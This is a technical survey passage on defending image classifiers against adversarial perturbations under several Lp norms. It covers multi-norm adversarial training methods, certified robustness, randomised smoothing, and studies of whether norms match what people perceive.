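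Scionis and colleagues plot one such reversal. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network that Wang and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks keeps 71.1% accuracy, while one that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms at once keeps 58.9%. At a larger budget, the Maini network is more accurate. The same happens under L-infinity on ImageNet, where a network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues leads Chen's by almost nine points at 4/255 but falls behind at a larger budget. The three Singh networks are more consistent, ranking among the top four of the ten ImageNet defences under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

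## Defending one network against several norms

A defender can rarely choose which norm an attacker uses. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On average, a network's robust accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under its most damaging norm than under L-infinity. For the networks trained against L-infinity, the most damaging norm was consistently L1.

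The usual measure of a defence against several norms is union accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack in every norm. It can't exceed the network's lowest robust accuracy in any single norm. *Generalist++* (2025) instead defines "union" as the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy. A network with 70% accuracy in one norm and 10% in the other would score 40% by that definition, but its union accuracy in the usual sense would be at most 10%.

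Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither. Most research has therefore tried to make a single network resist attacks under all the norms.

### A trade-off in a simple setting

For some data, no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved this with an example that has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

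- One strong feature, x₀, equals the label with a fixed probability, say 95%, and otherwise equals the opposite label.
- Each of n weak features follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is a constant divided by √n.

When n = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label. But the sum of all of them has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

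An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can move every weak feature by 0.04 toward the opposite label. If the label is +1, the mean of each weak feature falls from 0.02 to −0.02, its mean when the label is −1. The same attacker can move the strong feature by only 0.04, which is too little to flip it. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but using that budget on the weak features would shift their sum by only 2. The table shows how these attacks affect two simple classifiers.

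| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Under L-infinity, 0.04 | Under L1, 2 | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50.1% |

No way of combining the features can bring the average error below 1/2. Suppose the L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of an example labelled +1. The strong feature still points to +1 as often as before, but the weak ones now point to −1. If the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of an example labelled −1, the result also has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. The two perturbed examples follow the same distribution, so a classifier answers +1 equally often for both, although that answer is correct only for the first. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The accuracies under these two attacks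 therefore add up to 100%, and a better attack can only lower them, so no classifier has a lower average error than one that always answers +1.

Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. Their proof also covers other pairs of dual norms, but not L2, which is its own dual.

The result depends on the budgets. If the L1 budget were below 1, the attacker could not flip the strong feature, and a classifier that relied on it would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks. The result also depends on one feature carrying so much of the information about the label, which no single pixel does in a photograph. People can usually recognise a photograph after four of its pixels turn white or after every value moves by 8/255, so for photographs the two kinds of robustness are probably compatible at the standard budgets. Tramèr and Boneh don't claim otherwise. They hypothesise, but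 don't prove, that today's networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the toy data.

Measurements on real networks show that training against one attack can reduce robustness to another, but the effect is not always mutual. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considered 21 attacks, starting from a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L-infinity attacks. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter the content of an image instead of adding small noise, but training against most of the semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones.

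### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh adapted adversarial training to several norms in two ways. Both run a separate attack for each norm, such as L-infinity, L2 and L1, on every training image. The "max" strategy trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, which directly targets an attacker who picks the worst norm for each image. The "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbed images and averages their losses. With three norms, either strategy takes about three times as long as training against one.

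Their 2019 test on CIFAR-10 used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8.

| Trained against | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, avg | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without a trade-off, one network could match each specialist in its own norm, and its union accuracy could reach 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' figures. Max training came within about five points of that. A better L1 specialist would raise this ceiling, so it applies only to this architecture and training method.

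The union figure is also only 1.4 points below the L1 figure, so the network got most of the images it misclassified under L-infinity wrong under L1 too. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation.

Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks.

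The results on MNIST were much worse. Max training reached a union accuracy of 52.4% against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks combined, while the weakest of the three networks trained against a single norm kept 71.8% accuracy against attacks in that norm. Gradient masking was part of the reason, since the jointly trained networks learned the same threshold filters as the network trained only against L-infinity attacks.

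### Multi steepest descent

In max training, each attack searches its own norm ball and makes no use of what the others find. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the three attacks into one, which they call multi steepest descent (MSD). Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
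2. Take a sign step and project the result onto the L-infinity ball.
3. From the same starting point, take an L2 step and project onto the L2 ball.
4. Again from the same starting point, take a sparse L1 step and project onto the L1 ball.
5. Keep whichever of the three results has the highest loss.

The search can switch norms from one iteration to the next, and its final perturbation always lies in at least one of the balls. Because the three steps share one gradient, training takes about twice as long as for a single norm, whereas max and avg take three times as long.

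On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 under L-infinity, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for avg training and 34.9% for max training. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4%, max training 42.1% and avg training 34.9%, so the two older strategies ranked in the opposite order.

Maini and colleagues found the older strategies hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings they tried for max training gave a union accuracy above 40%, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% against gradient attacks alone, so most of the failures were cases of gradient masking. The older strategies gave reasonable results only after the researchers strengthened L1 training, using a larger L1 budget for avg and more restarts of the L1 attack for max. MSD produced fewer threshold filters, which probably explains much of its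 advantage on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reported an L1 accuracy of 53.0% for the MSD network and 54.0% for the avg network. Croce and Hein later ran the stronger L1-AutoAttack on both networks and measured 46.5% and 46.8%. The union accuracy of the MSD network is therefore at most 46.5%.

### Why L1 training fails suddenly

Maini and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network against L1 attacks alone. Its robust accuracy under L1 attacks was only 7.9%, compared with 46.6% for their L2-trained network. The L1-trained network resisted the L1 version of PGD, the attack used in its training, reasonably well, but it failed against attacks that use no gradients.

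Croce and Hein encountered the same problem and identified it as catastrophic overfitting, a collapse already known from single-step L-infinity training. With L1, it happened even when the training attack took many steps.

They have no final explanation, but they hypothesize that ordinary L1 PGD always changes about the same number of values, so the network isn't trained against most of what an L1 budget allows. L1-APGD varies that number as it runs. When they trained with ten steps of L1-APGD, starting with 5% of the values per step, the problem went away, and the network kept 60.3% accuracy at a budget of 12, more than eight points above any other network at the time.

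Tramèr and Boneh's appendix supports the hypothesis. A network they trained against SLIDE overfitted when the attack always changed the same share of the values per step. They solved this by drawing the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20% of the values, or 15 to 614 values on CIFAR-10. Both remedies make the attacks more varied, but neither experiment isolates the effect of variety, because L1-APGD is also a stronger attack than ordinary L1 PGD, and Tramèr and Boneh also doubled the number of L1 steps from 10 to 20.

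### An attacker who mixes norms

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one norm for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who combines norms, using a fraction β of the L-infinity budget and 1 − β of the L1 budget. With β = ½ and the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, this attacker can change every value by up to 4/255 and then use an L1 budget of 6 on a few values.

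An attacker gains nothing by mixing two attacks against a linear classifier. The mixture's effect is a weighted average of the effects of the two full attacks, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the full L-infinity attack raises the loss by 0.9 and the full L1 attack raises it by 0.5, half of each raises it by 0.7, which is less than the L-infinity attack achieves alone.

An attacker who mixes norms can reduce a non-linear classifier to chance even when attacks in either norm alone cannot. Tramèr and Boneh show this on their toy data with an L-infinity budget of 1.5η and an L1 budget of 3. They consider a classifier that adds only the sign of the strong feature to the weak features, which limits the harm an L1 attacker can do by pushing the strong feature far past zero. Its error is at most 35% when the attacker must choose one norm. But a mixed attacker can use two thirds of the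 L-infinity budget to bring the mean of every weak feature to zero and one third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The features then carry no information about the label, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

On CIFAR-10, the mixed attack lowered the max-trained network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that mixing norms is no stronger than choosing one, as expected of a network that is nearly linear close to each image, although accuracy did fall by about three points. Mixing L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts had a larger effect, lowering another network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. This kind of mixing helps the attacker even against linear classifiers.

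### What L1 and L-infinity robustness imply for L2

The mixed attacker's possible perturbations form the convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. A linear classifier that resists every perturbation in the two balls therefore also resists every perturbation in the hull. Croce and Hein calculated the size of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the hull.

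A short calculation gives nearly the whole answer. Let m be the margin by which a linear classifier prefers the correct label, and g its gradient. An L1 attack can reduce the margin by ε₁‖g‖∞ and an L-infinity attack by ε∞‖g‖₁. If the classifier resists both, neither amount exceeds m. Since no entry of g is larger than ‖g‖∞,

‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖∞ ‖g‖₁ ≤ m² / (ε₁ε∞)

An L2 perturbation of length r reduces the margin by at most r‖g‖₂, so the label is safe for any r below √(ε₁ε∞). Croce and Hein's exact radius is very slightly larger:

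r = ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − a + a²)

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For budgets of 12 and 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and a is 0.5, which gives r = 12/√382.25 ≈ 0.614. For any other norm Lp between L1 and L-infinity, the radius is

rₚ = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − a + a^q)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

With linearity, the guaranteed L2 radius rises from 0.22 to at least 0.5, the standard budget, and it does not shrink as images get larger.

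The hull is only a guide for deep networks, because they are not linear. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, tested how good a guide it is. They trained networks at several pairs of L1 and L-infinity budgets, from 6 and 16/255 to 24 and 4/255, chosen so that the hull always contained the same L2 ball. The L2 radius guaranteed without assuming linearity varied from 0.13 to 0.44 across these pairs, but the networks' measured L2 robustness hardly varied, as expected from the hull. However, all the networks started from the same L-infinity-trained network, which already had some L2 robustness.

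### Training on the two extremes

If a network that is robust to L1 and L-infinity attacks is also robust to L2 attacks, a defender can leave L2 attacks out of training. Croce and Hein's extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) runs only one attack on each batch of images, under either L1 or L-infinity, so it takes about as long as training against a single norm.

E-AT picks the norm for each batch at random, but is more likely to pick the one with the higher recent error. The probability of picking L1 is the recent L1 error divided by the sum of the recent L1 and L-infinity errors. For a network that starts with errors of 92.3% under L1 and 51.9% under L-infinity, this probability starts at 64% and falls as L1 robustness improves.

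The table compares the methods on the same small CIFAR-10 architecture at the standard budgets. The random-norm method (Madaan et al., 2021) picks one of the three norms for each batch with equal probability. The times come from shorter runs on the same architecture.

| Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
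| L2 only | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | – |
| L1 only | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | – |
| Random norm | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Avg | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

E-AT has slightly higher L2 accuracy than max training and MSD, even though they train on L2 attacks and it does not. Its union accuracy is 1.6 points below the best, but it takes only about a third of the time that max training takes.

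MSD no longer has the large lead over max training that it had in 2019. This fits Maini and colleagues' observation that max training depends heavily on how strong its L1 attack is. With every joint method, robust accuracy is now lowest against L-infinity attacks, and accuracy against the union of all the norms is at most two points lower still.

### Fine-tuning between norms

Training a large network against several norms from the beginning takes a lot of compute, so Croce and Hein used E-AT to briefly fine-tune networks that already resisted attacks in one norm. Three epochs, or passes through the training images, were enough on CIFAR-10. For the largest network, fine-tuning raised L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3% and L2 accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2%, but lowered L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. Union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, a record at the time.

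On ImageNet, a single epoch of fine-tuning produced the first networks reported to be robust to several norms. The best was a vision transformer whose union accuracy rose from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The budgets were 4/255 under L-infinity, 2 under L2 and 255 under L1. These figures aren't directly comparable with recent ones, because the L1 budget is more than six times the one in common use today and the L2 budget is a third smaller than today's.

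Fine-tuning a network against one norm can quickly make it less robust to another. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same large CIFAR-10 network against L1 alone, its accuracy reached 70.2% under L1 attacks but fell from 65.6% to 33.9% under L-infinity attacks. Fine-tuning an undefended network for several norms did not work well either.

The trade-off remains in large networks. The specialists with the largest architecture kept 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity, 81.7% under L2 and 70.2% under L1, so without a trade-off one network could have reached 65.6% union accuracy. The fine-tuned network fell 14 points short of that, compared with four points for max training in the small architecture. The short fine-tuning may explain some of the larger gap, since union accuracy kept improving with more epochs.

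Training on several norms also helped somewhat against perturbations not limited by any norm. Croce and Hein attacked a set of CIFAR-10 networks in eight other ways, including patches, picture frames, artificial fog and elastic distortion. The E-AT network withstood all eight attacks on 15.9% of the images, compared with 8.6% for the best single-norm network.

### Union accuracy since 2024

In 2024 Jiang and Singh published RAMP (robust method against multiple perturbations), which tries to limit the robustness a network loses during fine-tuning. For each image the network still classifies correctly under attack in one norm, RAMP penalizes the network if its output under attack in another norm is very different. It also mixes in gradients from ordinary training to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. RAMP raised the best union accuracy to 53.3% on CIFAR-10, two points above E-AT, and to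 29.1% on ImageNet.

*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's framework with a regularisation term based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports the highest union accuracy so far for a small CIFAR-10 network at two sets of budgets. Both sets limit L1 to 12. The first limits L-infinity to 2/255 and L2 to 0.5, and the second limits them to 8/255 and 1.5.

These budgets pose different problems from the standard ones. Moving every value by 2/255 gives an L2 length of 0.43, so at the smaller budgets the L2 ball contains the L-infinity cube, and results at those budgets concern only two norms. At the larger budgets, the L2 limit of 1.5 far exceeds the radius of 0.61 that the convex hull covers, so there is no reason to expect training on L1 and L-infinity alone to be enough.

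*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) replaces the single set of parameters with several expert networks, built from points along a curve that connects trained networks in parameter space. A router chooses how to use them for each image. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD and 15.9% for ERMC, another recent defence. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD and 37.5% for ERMC. The experts seem to help most under L1, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 28.4%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 is low mostly because the dataset has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images per class.

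Joint training from the beginning has also been extended to larger images. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes 100-epoch ImageNet runs against L-infinity and L1 attacks together, the same pair as in E-AT. But the gains in union accuracy have been modest. On CIFAR-10 at the standard budgets, the gain from E-AT to RAMP was smaller than the differences between architectures.

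### Certificates from linear regions

All these accuracies are upper estimates, whereas a certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. The convex hull gives such a proof for networks built from weighted sums and the ReLU function, max(0, z). These networks are exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space.

For each image, Croce and Hein compute the distance to the edge of its region and the distance to the decision boundary inside that region, and take the smaller. They do this in both L1 and L-infinity. Using the results as ε₁ and ε∞ in the hull formula gives a certified radius for every norm in between.

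In an ordinary network the regions are so small that the certificates are almost useless. Croce and Hein add a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes region edges and decision boundaries away from the training images in both L1 and L-infinity. It produced the first networks with useful proofs under L1, L2 and L-infinity at once, but the method works only for small networks and budgets. On CIFAR-10 they used budgets of 2 under L1 and 2/255 under L-infinity. For these budgets, the formula gives an L2 radius of 0.125, a quarter of the standard L2 budget.

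### Randomised smoothing and the number of values

Randomised smoothing scales to large networks because it ignores what happens inside them. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, asks the network for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives that label with probability p above one half, no L2 perturbation shorter than

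r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The worst case is a network whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the perturbation. If noise leaves the image on the correct side with probability p, the plane is exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) away. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the radius is 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this figure to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classifying each photograph. A radius of 0.5 is only a sixth of the L2 budget of 3.0 that attackers get in the standard tests.

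The certificate is far weaker under L-infinity. For an image with n values, the largest L-infinity cube that fits inside an L2 ball of radius r lets each value change by only r/√n. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of up to 2.3/255 per value on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it covers only a third of 1/255, which is less than the smallest change an image file can record.

Certifying the standard ImageNet L-infinity budget of 4/255 would take an L2 radius of 6.1. More sampling can't make the radius that large. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, that establishes only that p is above 99.993%, at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Reaching 6.1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6, more than the whole range from black to full brightness.

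Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind doesn't substantially reduce the amount that smoothing needs to protect every possible network against L-infinity attacks. Suppose an image has n values and the noise has a root-mean-square size of σ per value. Consider a network that multiplies each value by a fixed plus or minus sign and uses only the average of the results. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε that follows the pattern of signs shifts this average by exactly ε. Over all possible patterns, the mean square of the noise in the average is σ²/n, because the cross terms cancel. For at least one pattern, then, the root-mean-square noise in the average is no larger than σ/√n. If ε is several times that, the network can distinguish the perturbed image from the original almost every time, and smoothing can't keep their labels the same. To protect every possible network, σ must therefore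 be at least of the order of ε√n, which is also what Gaussian noise needs.

In 2020, Blum, Dick and colleagues proved a general version: for any p above 2, the noise has to grow in proportion to n^(1/2 − 1/p). These bounds apply to methods that treat the network as a black box. Certificates that use the network's weights, such as the one from linear regions, can avoid them, but have been hard to apply to large networks.

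Under L1, the certified radius does not depend on the number of values in the image. Suppose the noise added to each value is uniform between −λ and λ, and the top label has probability p under this noise. A perturbation δ shifts the cube of possible noise vectors, leaving at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of it outside the original cube. The top label's probability can fall by at most that fraction, so the label cannot change while ‖δ‖₁ is below λ(2p − 1). This radius never exceeds λ, so certifying the CIFAR-10 budget of 12 would require λ to be above 12, although the image values run only from 0 to 1.

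## Whether a norm measures what people notice

Under robust accuracy and certificates, a network counts as correct if it keeps its original label throughout the norm ball. This makes sense only if a person would also give every image in the ball that label. Many attackers also want nobody to notice the change, which is a stricter requirement because a person can see heavy noise on a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat.

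### The dispute over a 3 and a 7

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity norm by appealing to the precision of image files. Goodfellow later gave a different defense, arguing that an L-infinity limit stops an attacker from changing the true class and an L2 limit does not. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, showed three perturbations of a digit, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. One changed the true class, one was random noise that left it unchanged, and one made the image no longer a digit.

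Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) describe an earlier version of the example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. In that version, an L2 budget of 3.96 was enough to get from a natural 3 to a natural 7. Goodfellow compared this with an L-infinity budget of 3.96/28 ≈ 0.1414, where 28 is the square root of the number of pixels. The L-infinity budget is too small to redraw a 3 as a 7, because that requires turning some black pixels almost white.

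Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that the comparison was unfair to L2. The L-infinity cube of 0.1414 lies inside the L2 ball of 3.96, and if we ignore the limits on pixel values, the ball's volume is about 10²⁴⁵ times the cube's. With budgets like these, L2 will look worse whatever the images are. Setting both budgets to 0.1414 would be just as unfair to L-infinity, because the ball would then lie inside the cube.

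They suggest giving the two shapes equal volume instead. For large n, this requires

ε₂ ≈ √(2/(πe)) · √n · ε∞ ≈ 0.48 √n ε∞

When the two balls have equal volume, an L2 budget of 3.96 on MNIST corresponds to an L-infinity budget of about 0.29, twice what Goodfellow allowed. Fawzi and colleagues accept that L-infinity is probably the better choice for MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white. Their counterexample is a set of drawings of sports balls in which the grey parts have a value of about 0.9 and the white parts 1. No two drawings differ by more than 0.11 in any pixel, so an L-infinity budget of 0.11 lets an attacker turn a basketball into a football. The L2 ball of equal volume excludes that change, but only because the drawings differ in roughly a quarter of their pixels or more.

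Fawzi and colleagues are right that the original example settles nothing, but equal volume is not an obviously better standard. By volume, nearly all the perturbations in either shape look like noise, whereas an attacker looks for rare ones. A more useful test is whether a budget can allow harmless changes and still exclude those that alter the class. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives figures for this. The table shows the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes under each norm, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. The last row compares a 4 with a noisy copy of itself.

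| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in L0: a 3 and a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| Closest in L1: a 7 and a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Closest in L2: a 4 and a 9 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest in L-infinity: a 4 and a 9 | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

An L-infinity budget between 0.3 and 0.76 allows the noise but excludes all of these changes of class. No budget in the other three norms does both. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples, and that the advice is mainly against using L2.

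This argument is stronger than the one from 2016, but the table measures the distance between real digits, and an attacker doesn't have to go that far. A person may start to see a 9 when the image has moved only half that distance.

### Small changes that alter the digit

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not a person's. A change within the norm limit can also do the reverse, making people see a different digit while the network keeps its original answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist norm-bounded attacks are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore all changes within the limit, including any that alter what people see.

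Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often these changes exist. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their algorithm took training digits from other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly to line up with the original, and chose the closest. The difference between the two images was the perturbation. Under L0, the algorithm also tested parts of the difference, and in one case it turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The researchers made some more examples by hand. They counted an example as successful if more than 70% of the people labelling it agreed on a new digit.

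| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is close to the equal-volume budget in the dispute and is standard for MNIST defences such as Mądry and colleagues'. Within that budget, an attacker can change the true class of about a quarter of the digits. At 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, so the old and new strokes are nearly the same grey. A filter that rounds every pixel to black or white would restore the original digit, and a standard test would count the original label as correct even where people now read a different digit.

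Tramèr and colleagues tried these images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and on 12% of the handmade ones, where it did about as well as guessing among ten digits. The certificate was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network would keep its label, and people had changed theirs on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

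A norm doesn't rank images by similarity as people do. A distance is aligned if every image with the same true label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. If a distance is not aligned, some image with the same label as x lies farther away than ε*, the distance from x to the nearest image of another class. A network trained with a budget below ε* may misclassify that image. If the budget is larger than ε*, training teaches the network to give the wrong label to the nearest image of the other class. Using a single budget for a whole dataset makes this worse, because ε* differs from image to image.

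Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any image by finding the nearest example. A perfect replacement for norms is therefore unrealistic.

The evidence for this trade-off comes almost entirely from MNIST, the only image dataset at the time on which networks withstood large perturbations. For ImageNet, the researchers show that an L2 change of 19, more than six times the standard budget of 3.0, can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch in place. They expect the trade-off to appear on photographs once networks can resist larger changes.

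### How people label perturbed photographs

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with a total of 399 participants. Each participant chose labels for 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, and a second saw images altered to fool a network trained by Mądry and colleagues. A third saw images that stayed within the same or a similar distance of the originals but were designed to mislead people as well.

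For L0, a member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing an average of about 35 pixels (4.5%). For L2 and L-infinity, the researchers guided the attack with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. They kept similarity high for the second group and low for the third. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

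| Norm and dataset | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Participants misidentified the edited digits but rated their certainty at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3 for the misleading photographs. This suggests that the edits had turned the digits into other digits but had only made many of the photographs hard to recognise.

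Every CIFAR-10 image within the L-infinity limit of 0.1 is also within the L2 limit of 6, because changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 5.5. An L2 attacker could therefore have used the same images that reduced accuracy to 36%, so the table can't show that L-infinity is worse than L2 for photographs. The difference in the table comes from how the researchers searched, or from the particular images and participants.

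The L2 limit was also 12 times today's standard CIFAR-10 budget, and the L-infinity limit was about three times the standard. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people. They also stress that published adversarial examples may be hard to notice even if the limit also allows images that are easy to notice.

### Large changes that people overlook

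A norm can also be far too strict. If a white square of 16 by 16 pixels on a black CIFAR-10 image moves one pixel to the right, 16 pixels turn black along its left edge and 16 turn white along its right. Each pixel has three color values, so 96 values change across the full range. The change has an L1 norm of 96, an L2 norm of 9.8 and an L-infinity norm of 1. These are 8, 20 and 32 times the standard budgets, though few people would notice the shift.

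Much the same is true of photographs. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly to fool a network. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The overall change had an L2 norm of at least 15.8, and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87. Adversarial training within a norm ball does not guarantee protection against such changes, and *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that L-infinity-trained networks remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

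Adding rotations to the threat model would cover this case, but Sharif and colleagues warn that combining measures doesn't necessarily help. If an attacker may use either a small rotation or a change within a norm ball, they can still use any misleading image inside the ball.

### When people start to notice

Labelling an image correctly is easier than noticing that someone has altered it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested when people first notice a change. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until they noticed it. They could also step back to the original. The analysis includes the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

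The results allow a rough check of the standard ImageNet budgets. The table converts three of the study's medians to the 0-to-1 scale. The scattered dots are 96 random pixels with all three colours changed.

| Photograph and pattern | Median size when noticed | Standard ImageNet budget |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, FGSM | Average change of 4.0/255 | L-infinity: 4/255 |
| Macaw, PGD | Root-mean-square change of 2.0/255 | L2: 3.0, or 2.0/255 per value |
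| Panda, scattered dots | L1 sum of 35 | L1: 40 |

All three standard budgets are close to what the median participant could just see. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the photograph and the pattern, but it gives no reason to think that one budget is much more visible than the others. People also do worse when the task is harder. In a pilot experiment, McNeal and Ratan Murty found that people could not detect noise with an L2 norm of 5 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 3.3/255 per value.

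Perturbations of the same photograph can become noticeable at very different values of a norm, which would not happen if people judged changes by that norm. On the cat photograph, participants noticed a pattern covering 8 by 12 pixels at a median of 35 steps out of 255, and one covering 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 12.

| Pattern | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
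| Rectangle | 288 | 40 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Square | 30,603 | 1,440 | 8.2 | 1.47 | 0.05 |

Measured by L1, the square had to be 36 times as large as the rectangle before people saw it. Measured by L-infinity, the rectangle had to be three times as large as the square. L1 therefore overstates how visible a widespread change is, and L-infinity understates it. The L3 norm, which lies between L2 and L-infinity, comes closest to matching what people saw in this comparison, and Sen and colleagues found that it also best fitted their results as a whole.

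No norm can fit all the results, however, because people notice some parts of an image more than others. Changing 288 red values around the cat's eyes became noticeable at 37 steps, while changing 288 randomly chosen red values became noticeable at 62. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size in every norm. On the panda, a change to the whole image became noticeable at 9.5 steps and a change to the central square at 6, although the change to the whole image is larger in every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the square. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at half the full range.

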